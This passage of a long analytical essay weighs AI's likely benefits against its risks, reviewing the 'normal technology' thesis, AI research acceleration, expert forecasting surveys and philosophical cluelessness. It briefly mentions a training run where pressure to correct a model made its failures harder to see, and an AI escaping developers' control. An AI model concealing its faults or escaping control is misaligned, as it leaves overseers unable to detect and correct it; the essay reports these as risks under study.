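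Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make a stronger claim than Amodei. They argue that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, watching for problems and fixing them. This worked for cars and aeroplanes. It also made language models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. If they are right, their argument supplies much of what Amodei's case for benefits leaves out.

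But trial and error made aeroplanes safe because crashes were obvious and left most people alive to learn from them. In Google's training run, the pressure to correct a model made its failures harder to see. Trial and error also deals with accidents and misaligned goals, and does little to stop a government or company from using an obedient AI to seize power. The method deserves a good deal of confidence when failures are visible and limited, but extending that confidence to a superintelligence assumes that its failures will be too.

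The optimists have therefore shown that the gains could be very large, and dismissing those gains would bias an estimate of AI's net effect as much as dismissing the risk of extinction would. Whether the net effect is positive depends on whether people can control AI, and the optimists' evidence on that is mixed.

### AI as a normal technology

Both Amodei and MIRI expect AI to change the world within years of becoming powerful enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question that assumption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so AI could be transformative and still be normal in their sense. They expect the transformation to take decades, with harms that societies can mostly manage as they arise.

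Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, divides the process into stages. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a tool for editing code. Early users try the products, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. Tests of a model's ability measure only the first stage, and there is a large gap between a capable model and a useful product.

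The argument still draws partly on the history of factories, which took decades to reorganise around electric motors. But its main premise is that an AI model gains power only as fast as people and institutions give it power. Before a hospital lets an AI make important decisions, the AI has to do well on less important ones, so its faults should appear while they are still easy to fix.

Medicine provided a good example in October 2026, when Microsoft reported a system far better than doctors at difficult diagnoses and Utah began a trial that lets another company's AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review each one afterwards up to the 500th patient. After that, only a weekly sample is checked.

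Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2025 they wrote that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects, even if companies announce that they have reached human-level AI. In July they suggested that AI could slow science, because producing more research is not the same as making more progress. This directly challenges Amodei. In a September guide, they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

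The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that *AI as Normal Technology* may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035. The LessWrong version of the reply argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies, because effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

AI can also spread quickly where no institution slows it down. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026), Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half. But setting up an account is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital, so this is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor.

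Criminals do not need anyone's approval either. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That was about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when there were fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a similar rise in November, but said that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). AI spread faster among attackers than the theory suggests, but the harm was still manageable.

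Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about rare catastrophes. If AI helps to design a deadly virus, one group of terrorists is enough to cause a catastrophe, however slowly most hospitals and factories adopt AI. An AI that escapes its developers' control could also do harm before it was widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, meaning defences that work whatever the source of an attack, but nobody has tested those defences against a catastrophic attack of this kind.

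We can therefore be fairly confident in their argument about wages, medicine and most of the economy over the next decade, but much less confident in it about extinction. They mainly argue that the effects will be smaller and slower than others expect. Even if they are right, a normal technology can do more harm than good. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect limited change range from very optimistic to pessimistic, and a legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that the argument does not cover laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

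### How fast AI research is speeding up

AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so slow diffusion is least likely to hold back progress there. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

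Amadori and colleagues cite earlier METR research in which the length of the tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, task length grows 3.3-fold in a year. If progress were twice as fast, with a doubling every three and a half months, task length would grow almost 11-fold in a year.

This is still well short of the sudden jump that Collier thinks MIRI's argument needs. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years at current rates, and he puts the probability of much faster progress at 10 to 20 per cent. Full automation had not arrived by late 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth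 of experiments (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. Current models seem much better at speeding up well-defined work than at finding new ideas.

Faster progress would bring the benefits Amodei describes sooner, but it would also leave less time to learn from failures. Suppose models take four years to go from harmless to possibly uncontrollable, and developers need a year to find and correct each kind of fault. They have time for four rounds of correction. If capabilities advance twice as fast, they have time for only two, unless AI speeds up safety research as well. Kraus considers AI's help with safety research perhaps the most important reason for optimism. MIRI doubts that it will work, because an AI clever enough to solve alignment might already be too dangerous to trust.

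## What forecasters expect from AI and how much their numbers tell us

Arguments about how AI works can show that an outcome is possible but rarely how probable it is, so researchers have asked large groups of people for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to collect such estimates regularly. Its members are AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Three surveys in the spring and summer of 2026 covered AI's overall effect, its risks and its benefits.

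### How large and how good

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. Levels 9 and 10 correspond roughly to transformative AI, so the experts gave it about a one in three chance by 2040.

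Some 264 experts and superforecasters had answered the same question nine months earlier, and their expectations have since risen. The average level they expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. But the scale measures only how large an effect is, not whether it is good or bad, so a technology that ended civilisation would score at least as high as one that eliminated disease.

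When asked separately whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5 per cent of experts, 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 42 per cent of the public expected a somewhat or very positive effect. Most experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4 per cent thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

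These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how much good or harm each person expects. Someone could reasonably answer "somewhat positive" because that is the most likely result, and still believe the expected net impact is negative. The question also leaves out other countries and everything after the mid-2040s.

### The risk of a catastrophe

The ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophes in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe.

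| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it. This makes the figures harder to use, because a war that would have happened without AI does not count against AI's net impact, even if armies use AI to fight it.

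Experts also gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. We can learn little from these forecasts about whether AI will do more good than harm, since cars kill more than a million people a year and most people still think they are worth having.

Forecasters' answers depend heavily on the size of the disaster they are asked about. *New paper*, a summary of another survey of 272 experts, reports that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The panel's figure was far lower, at 1 per cent, but its definition of a catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths, while the surveyed experts could count a million deaths or $100 billion of financial losses.

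Some of the expected harms are political or financial. Experts saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. They expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow.

### Health, wealth and happiness

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the benefits. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, because these diseases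 kill mainly where people are poor and health care is inadequate. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

American life expectancy is now 79 years. The median expert expected it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 95 if progress is rapid and machines surpass the best humans. Reaching 95 would mean a gain of 16 years between 2023 and 2100, which is only about a quarter faster than the gain of about 13 years over the previous 77 years. Amodei's prediction of a century of medical progress in a decade is far more optimistic.

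Growth forecasts were similarly modest. If AI progressed rapidly, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5 per cent a year in 2050, compared with about 2 per cent recently, and saw a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10 per cent. Poorer countries were expected to grow by about 6 per cent, much as they did in the 2000s. One reason the forecast wasn't higher is that AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The 5 per cent forecast for advanced economies is half the growth rate in Jones's model and a sixth of the maximum in Growiec and Prettner's.

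Forecasters expected life satisfaction to rise very little. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced. Forecasters pointed out that the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic had barely moved the average. So if we measure welfare by how satisfied people say they are with their lives, most of the extra wealth adds very little to it, and the main benefit of AI is that people live longer.

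*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examines why experts disagree about the future of the American economy. The researchers asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, which let them separate disagreement about AI's abilities from disagreement about the effects of those abilities. Most of the long-run disagreement was about the effects. Two economists can therefore see AI improve as fast as both expected and still disagree about whether it will transform the economy.

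### What AI researchers thought in 2023

The panel's question about whether AI's effect would be positive or negative covered only the United States. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about the long-run effect on humanity in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent between five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

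About 68 per cent of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent. The median for an extremely good outcome was 10 per cent, twice the median for an extremely bad one. For a researcher who gave both median answers, the two extremes together have a negative expected value if extinction is more than twice as bad as rapid human flourishing is good.

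Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so the sample could be biased. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject beforehand. Most groups responded at similar rates, and Grace and colleagues saw no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. This makes it less likely that activists dominated the survey, but it also means most answers came from people who had not studied the question closely.

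Small changes in wording had large effects on the forecasts. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. If wording can move a date by decades, a difference of a few percentage points between estimates of the chance of extinction deserves little weight.

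### Setting the harms against the benefits

The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's forecasts of risks and benefits without combining them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) provides a precedent for combining the two, weighing the benefits of science against the danger of biological catastrophe. It calls forecasts from an earlier tournament the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, but adds that they are not necessarily correct.

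We can try a similar calculation with the panel's medians. Rapid progress raises the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 from 2 to 10 per cent, or by eight percentage points. Suppose 9 billion people are alive when it happens. If it kills a tenth of them, the minimum to count as a catastrophe, the extra risk adds 0.08 × 900 million = 72 million expected deaths. If it kills everyone, the figure is 720 million. The main benefit the panel expressed in lives is 1.15 million fewer deaths a year from the three diseases in 2050. If that reduction lasted fifty years, rapid progress would save about 57 million people.

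| Deaths in a catastrophe | Expected extra deaths | Deaths from disease prevented | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the world | 72 million | 57 million | −15 million |
| Everyone | 720 million | 57 million | −663 million |

On this count rapid progress does more harm than good, but the result in the first row is too close to rely on. Malaria kills mostly small children, who lose more years of life than the average victim of a catastrophe would. If each person saved from disease gains 50 years and each victim of a catastrophe loses 40, the gain and the loss in that row both come to about 2.9 billion years of life.

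Longer lives can reverse the result. For someone with 40 years left, an 8 per cent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 3.2 years. If the catastrophe kills only one person in ten, the expected loss is about four months. Americans could gain as much as ten years, but they are about 4 per cent of the world's people. If nobody else gained anything, the average gain worldwide would be about five months, slightly more than the smaller loss but much less than the larger one. If everyone gained ten years, the gain would be about three times the larger loss.

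The ten-year figure describes death rates in 2100, so most people alive today would gain much less than that. If future generations count, their loss can outweigh everything in the table. Whether the result is positive or negative therefore depends on three things the panel's forecasts don't settle: how many people a catastrophe would kill, how widely the medical benefits spread and whose welfare counts.

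### Why the medians cannot be combined

The calculation also subtracts one median from another, so the result may not match what any forecaster believes. The table gives an example with three invented forecasters, in millions of lives.

| | Lives lost | Lives saved | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 60 | +59 |
| Ben | 70 | 200 | +130 |
| Cara | 1,000 | 50 | −950 |
| Median | 70 | 60 | +59 |
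| Mean | 357 | 103 | −254 |

The median loss is 70 million and the median gain is 60 million, a difference of −10 million. But two of the three forecasters expect a net gain, and the median of the three individual balances is +59 million. The mean balance is −254 million because Cara expects such a large loss. So whether the same forecasts give a net gain or a net loss depends on how they are combined.

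If we want a typical forecaster's view, we should work out each person's balance of harms and benefits and take the median. If we want an expected value and think the three forecasters are equally likely to be right, we should use the mean. Both methods require each person's full set of answers. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of catastrophic risk that each expert attributed to AI, and it could do the same kind of calculation for harms and benefits.

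Even a proper calculation would compare rapid AI progress with slow progress, so it would not give AI's net impact. The slow scenario also includes a lot of AI, which may account for some of its 2 per cent risk. Speed may also not be the only cause of the eight-point difference between the scenarios. If forecasters imagine that rapid progress would come from a reckless race between companies, some of the difference is due to the recklessness, and equally fast but careful progress would be safer.

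### The tournament of 2022

People often compare such estimates with those from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and finally argued with the other group and revised their forecasts again.

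Grace and colleagues list the tournament's median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent, the AI experts 3 per cent and the specialists in existential risk 4.75 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and payments for persuading others. Wording affected the answers here too. When the organisers asked members of the public about the same risk in two ways, the answers were nearly a million times lower in the version that gave examples of other unlikely events.

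*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find the source of the disagreement. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried, and had them work on the question for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Much of the disagreement came from different views of how the world works in general, so further discussion of AI alone was unlikely to settle it.

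### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should not base policy on numbers like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

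A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases. This works for car insurance, where a different choice of data might change the estimate by about 20 per cent. It works less well for political events, since a country's departure from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as the past cases. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

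A good theory can also produce a probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can calculate how often to expect a very large one. AI risk depends on inventions and governments, for which no comparable theory exists.

Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They consider the 2022 tournament the best exercise of its kind, but the answers varied enormously. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. The participants' written reasons were speculation of the sort anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of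 how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

We often trust the judgement of people who have been right before, even if they can't explain their reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe them. Forecasts about extinction also take too long to check.

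### A hundred million forecasts

They add that even a long record cannot reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. Suppose that two forecasters, F and G, each estimate the probabilities of many events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below 1 per cent, so G calls a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred event. They receive logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The calculation has four steps:

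1. Only about one event in 100 has a true probability below 1 per cent. On all the others, F and G give equally good forecasts.
2. On that one event, G's expected score is worse by something like 0.01.
3. F's average advantage per forecast is therefore about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
4. After N forecasts, luck typically moves an average score by about √(0.1/N). For this to be well below 0.0001, N has to be about a hundred million.

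The number is about a trillion with the squared-error scores Tetlock used. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

That is too strong, because F and G answer different questions in the example, so each has separate luck. If they answer the same questions, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Asking only about rare events reduces the number much further. Suppose somebody gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are in fact almost impossible. Probably none will happen, but if 1 per cent had been right for each, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of none happening.

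We can therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks. But someone could judge other small risks, such as earthquakes or coups, perfectly and still be wrong about AI, and more questions about those risks wouldn't reveal the error. So the argument from unfamiliar subjects weakens the forecasts more than the argument from arithmetic does.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts err towards pessimism. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and some give a high estimate of doom to signal commitment to a cause. Logarithmic scoring may also raise estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5 per cent. But the average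 is also the right number for calculating an expected net impact, so this effect of the scoring is not a bias.

### Replies to the objection

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues in reply that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including people who use words instead of numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast too, and readers interpret such words very differently. Hickman had a professional interest in the question, having worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, but the point is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that a 15 per cent risk of doom is about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their limit for optimism at around 0.015 per cent.

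We can also use numerical forecasts to see what would change a person's mind. In Hickman's example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. The first sees a 1 per cent chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second already expects such an attack, so it would hardly change their estimate.

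The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times this person's original estimate. The mistake in the example supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only said that the risk was "very low".

Hickman also describes how forecasts improved as evidence came in before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 the combined forecast on Metaculus gave the invasion a 34 per cent chance. It rose to 45 per cent by 28 January and 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This example supports the use of forecasting, but it doesn't answer the objection about AI, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine in 2014, satellite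 images showed its troops, and everyone learned the outcome within weeks.

A reader replied differently in a comment below the original essay, arguing that if the probabilities are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's defence is that the burden of proof is unequal, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and they do not think a guess qualifies.

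That may be a sound principle for legislators, but we can't use it to judge whether AI will do more good than harm. Replacing an unreliable 5 per cent with zero is also a guess, and it favours the optimists. If we discard the forecasts of catastrophe, we should also discard the forecasts of benefits in the rapid scenario, since nobody has observed medicine or growth in a world with such machines either.

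Another commenter noted that we don't know how much human effort to prevent harm each forecaster has assumed, which affects any use of these figures. One forecaster may give 2 per cent because they think the danger is small, and another because they think it is so large that governments are bound to act. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, but forecasters can't make a similar assumption about AI, because companies make their products more controllable as an ordinary part of developing them.

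### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025 some of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

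Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for experts. The forecasts for green technology were too high. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

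The forecasters who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not agree about the long-term risks, which makes it harder to decide whose views to give more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The experts' better record on AI progress is only a weak reason to prefer their higher estimates of AI risk, because predicting a test score requires different knowledge from predicting how a society will respond to a superintelligence.

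Forecasters who expected very fast progress have done better on technical tests, but not on everything else. Epoch AI reviewed predictions about 2025 by 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on a test of very hard mathematics (40 per cent predicted, 40.7 per cent achieved) and on one of machine-learning research. But they underestimated revenue, one sign of AI's benefits. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion at the end of the year, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. They also underestimated one sign of its harms, giving only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

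Some of the panel's forecasts are already out of date. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of computer code, and two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If the 60 per cent were spread evenly over the years to 2040, the chance of this happening by November 2026 would have been less than 5 per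 cent.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 were less accurate. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Forecasts of software work have also become outdated quickly. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. One model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

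These mistakes suggest that we should give the rapid scenario more weight, but it is hard to say how much weight the experts gave it to begin with. In the panel's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. But someone who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose it would give the same answer as someone who is merely guessing. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

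Suppose we leave out the moderate scenario and raise the probability of rapid progress from 25 to 75 per cent. Using the panel's medians, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 rises from 4 to 8 per cent, and expected deaths from the three diseases in 2050 fall from about 1.4 million to 0.8 million. People who underestimate how fast AI will progress therefore underestimate both its harms and its benefits, and they cannot tell which is larger just by correcting that error.

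## Uncertainty about distant consequences

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel only about effects AI would have by 2100. If humanity survives, most of the people AI affects will live after that, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell whether such distant effects will be good or bad, even on average. Their argument was originally about much smaller acts than building AI.

### How far the effects of an act reach

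A priest in Passau, Germany, said that his predecessor, as a boy, had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses the story to show that an act with excellent immediate consequences can have terrible ones later. The same is true of everything that led to the rescue, including the rescuer's parents' decision to have a child.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that such cases are normal. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) break his argument into steps:

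1. An act that changes who is born typically has enormous and unpredictable effects.
2. Many important acts change who is born, and so do a great many trivial ones.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore "a drop in the ocean".

Lenman concluded that consequences cannot be the whole basis of ethics, because we know almost nothing about them. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains the second step with the example of helping an old woman across the road. Helping her slightly delays them both, and then everyone whose path they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child, who will do different things and have different descendants.

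An act that changes which children are born goes on having effects for as long as there are people, so its effects do not die away like ripples on a pond, as earlier philosophers had hoped. The good and bad effects will not cancel out either. Suppose an act changes 10,000 later events, each equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. Some of the changes offset one another, but the total is still, on average, about 80 units above or below zero. Greaves accepts that a small kindness therefore has close to a 50 per cent chance of actually making the world better over all time.

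### Why most unknown effects cancel in expectation

The difficulty is much smaller if we judge acts by their expected value. We can imagine a chain of events in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her leads to one. Greaves argues that we should give the two chains the same probability. They then cancel exactly when we compare the expected values of the two acts, even though the actual effects will not cancel. She calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. The same reasoning explains why nobody doubts the value of eradicating smallpox just because we can imagine it leading to a disaster, since we can as easily imagine a disaster that results from leaving smallpox alone.

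Lenman rejects this answer because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can produce contradictions. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be 1/2 when we compare red with not red, but 1/10 when we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People rely on some version of it whenever they assume that a coin they know nothing about has an even chance of landing heads.

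Nobody has worked out exactly where the principle of indifference applies, and *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves has not found a real boundary between harmless cases and harmful ones. But two stories that mirror each other exactly are about as strong a case for applying it as there could be. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, also finds Lenman too pessimistic, because certain patterns of action statistically tend to have better consequences. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply to Lenman's article of the same name, points out that consequences we cannot predict still matter.

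### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks cases of complex cluelessness are harder. In these cases, we have some reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is giving away bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose lives the nets save. Those children will grow up and have children of their own, which increases the population, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. The studies that Mogensen reviews disagree about how far the second effect offsets the first. A larger population might damage the environment, or it might produce more inventors. Foreign funding might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. These arguments concern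 different subjects and rest on different evidence, so indifference gives us no reason to think they cancel out.

In Aaronson's example, burning coal could help to prevent an ice age because carbon dioxide warms the planet. No equally plausible story suggests that burning less coal would prevent one, so this isn't a case of simple cluelessness either. On its own, this consideration is fairly easy to weigh, because scientists can estimate when an ice age might come. Complex cluelessness arises when many such considerations point in different directions and we can't put them on a common scale.

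### Probabilities without a single number

One response to complex cluelessness is to replace a single probability with an imprecise one, which is a range that includes every value the evidence allows. Suppose a technology's long-run effect will be either +1 or −1, and the evidence allows any chance of the good outcome from 0.4 to 0.7. For a chance p, the expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is −0.2 at the bottom of the range and +0.4 at the top, so the evidence doesn't determine whether the expected value is positive or negative.

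A small definite benefit may not be enough to show that the technology's expected value is positive. If the technology will also certainly bring a gain of 0.05 in the next decade, the expected value lies between −0.15 and +0.45, so it could still be negative or positive. The gain would have to be more than 0.2 to make the whole range positive. But if p were exactly 0.5, the long-run part would be zero, and any definite gain would make the expected value positive. Taking the middle of the range for p, 0.55, would also give a clear answer, but it would mean choosing a single probability after all.

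Mogensen applies this to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen uses a rule under which we must prefer one option only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment of probabilities the evidence allows. By this rule, someone who cares equally about everyone need not prefer the malaria charity.

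Tiny changes in the risk of human extinction could outweigh everything else. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate, which Bostrom considers conservative, that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving one life is worth as much as cutting the risk by one part in ten million billion. Nobody can show that bed nets do not raise the risk by that much through their effects on population, the environment or the pace of invention. Mogensen is also sceptical that impartial people must support work on extinction risks from AI, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its aim.

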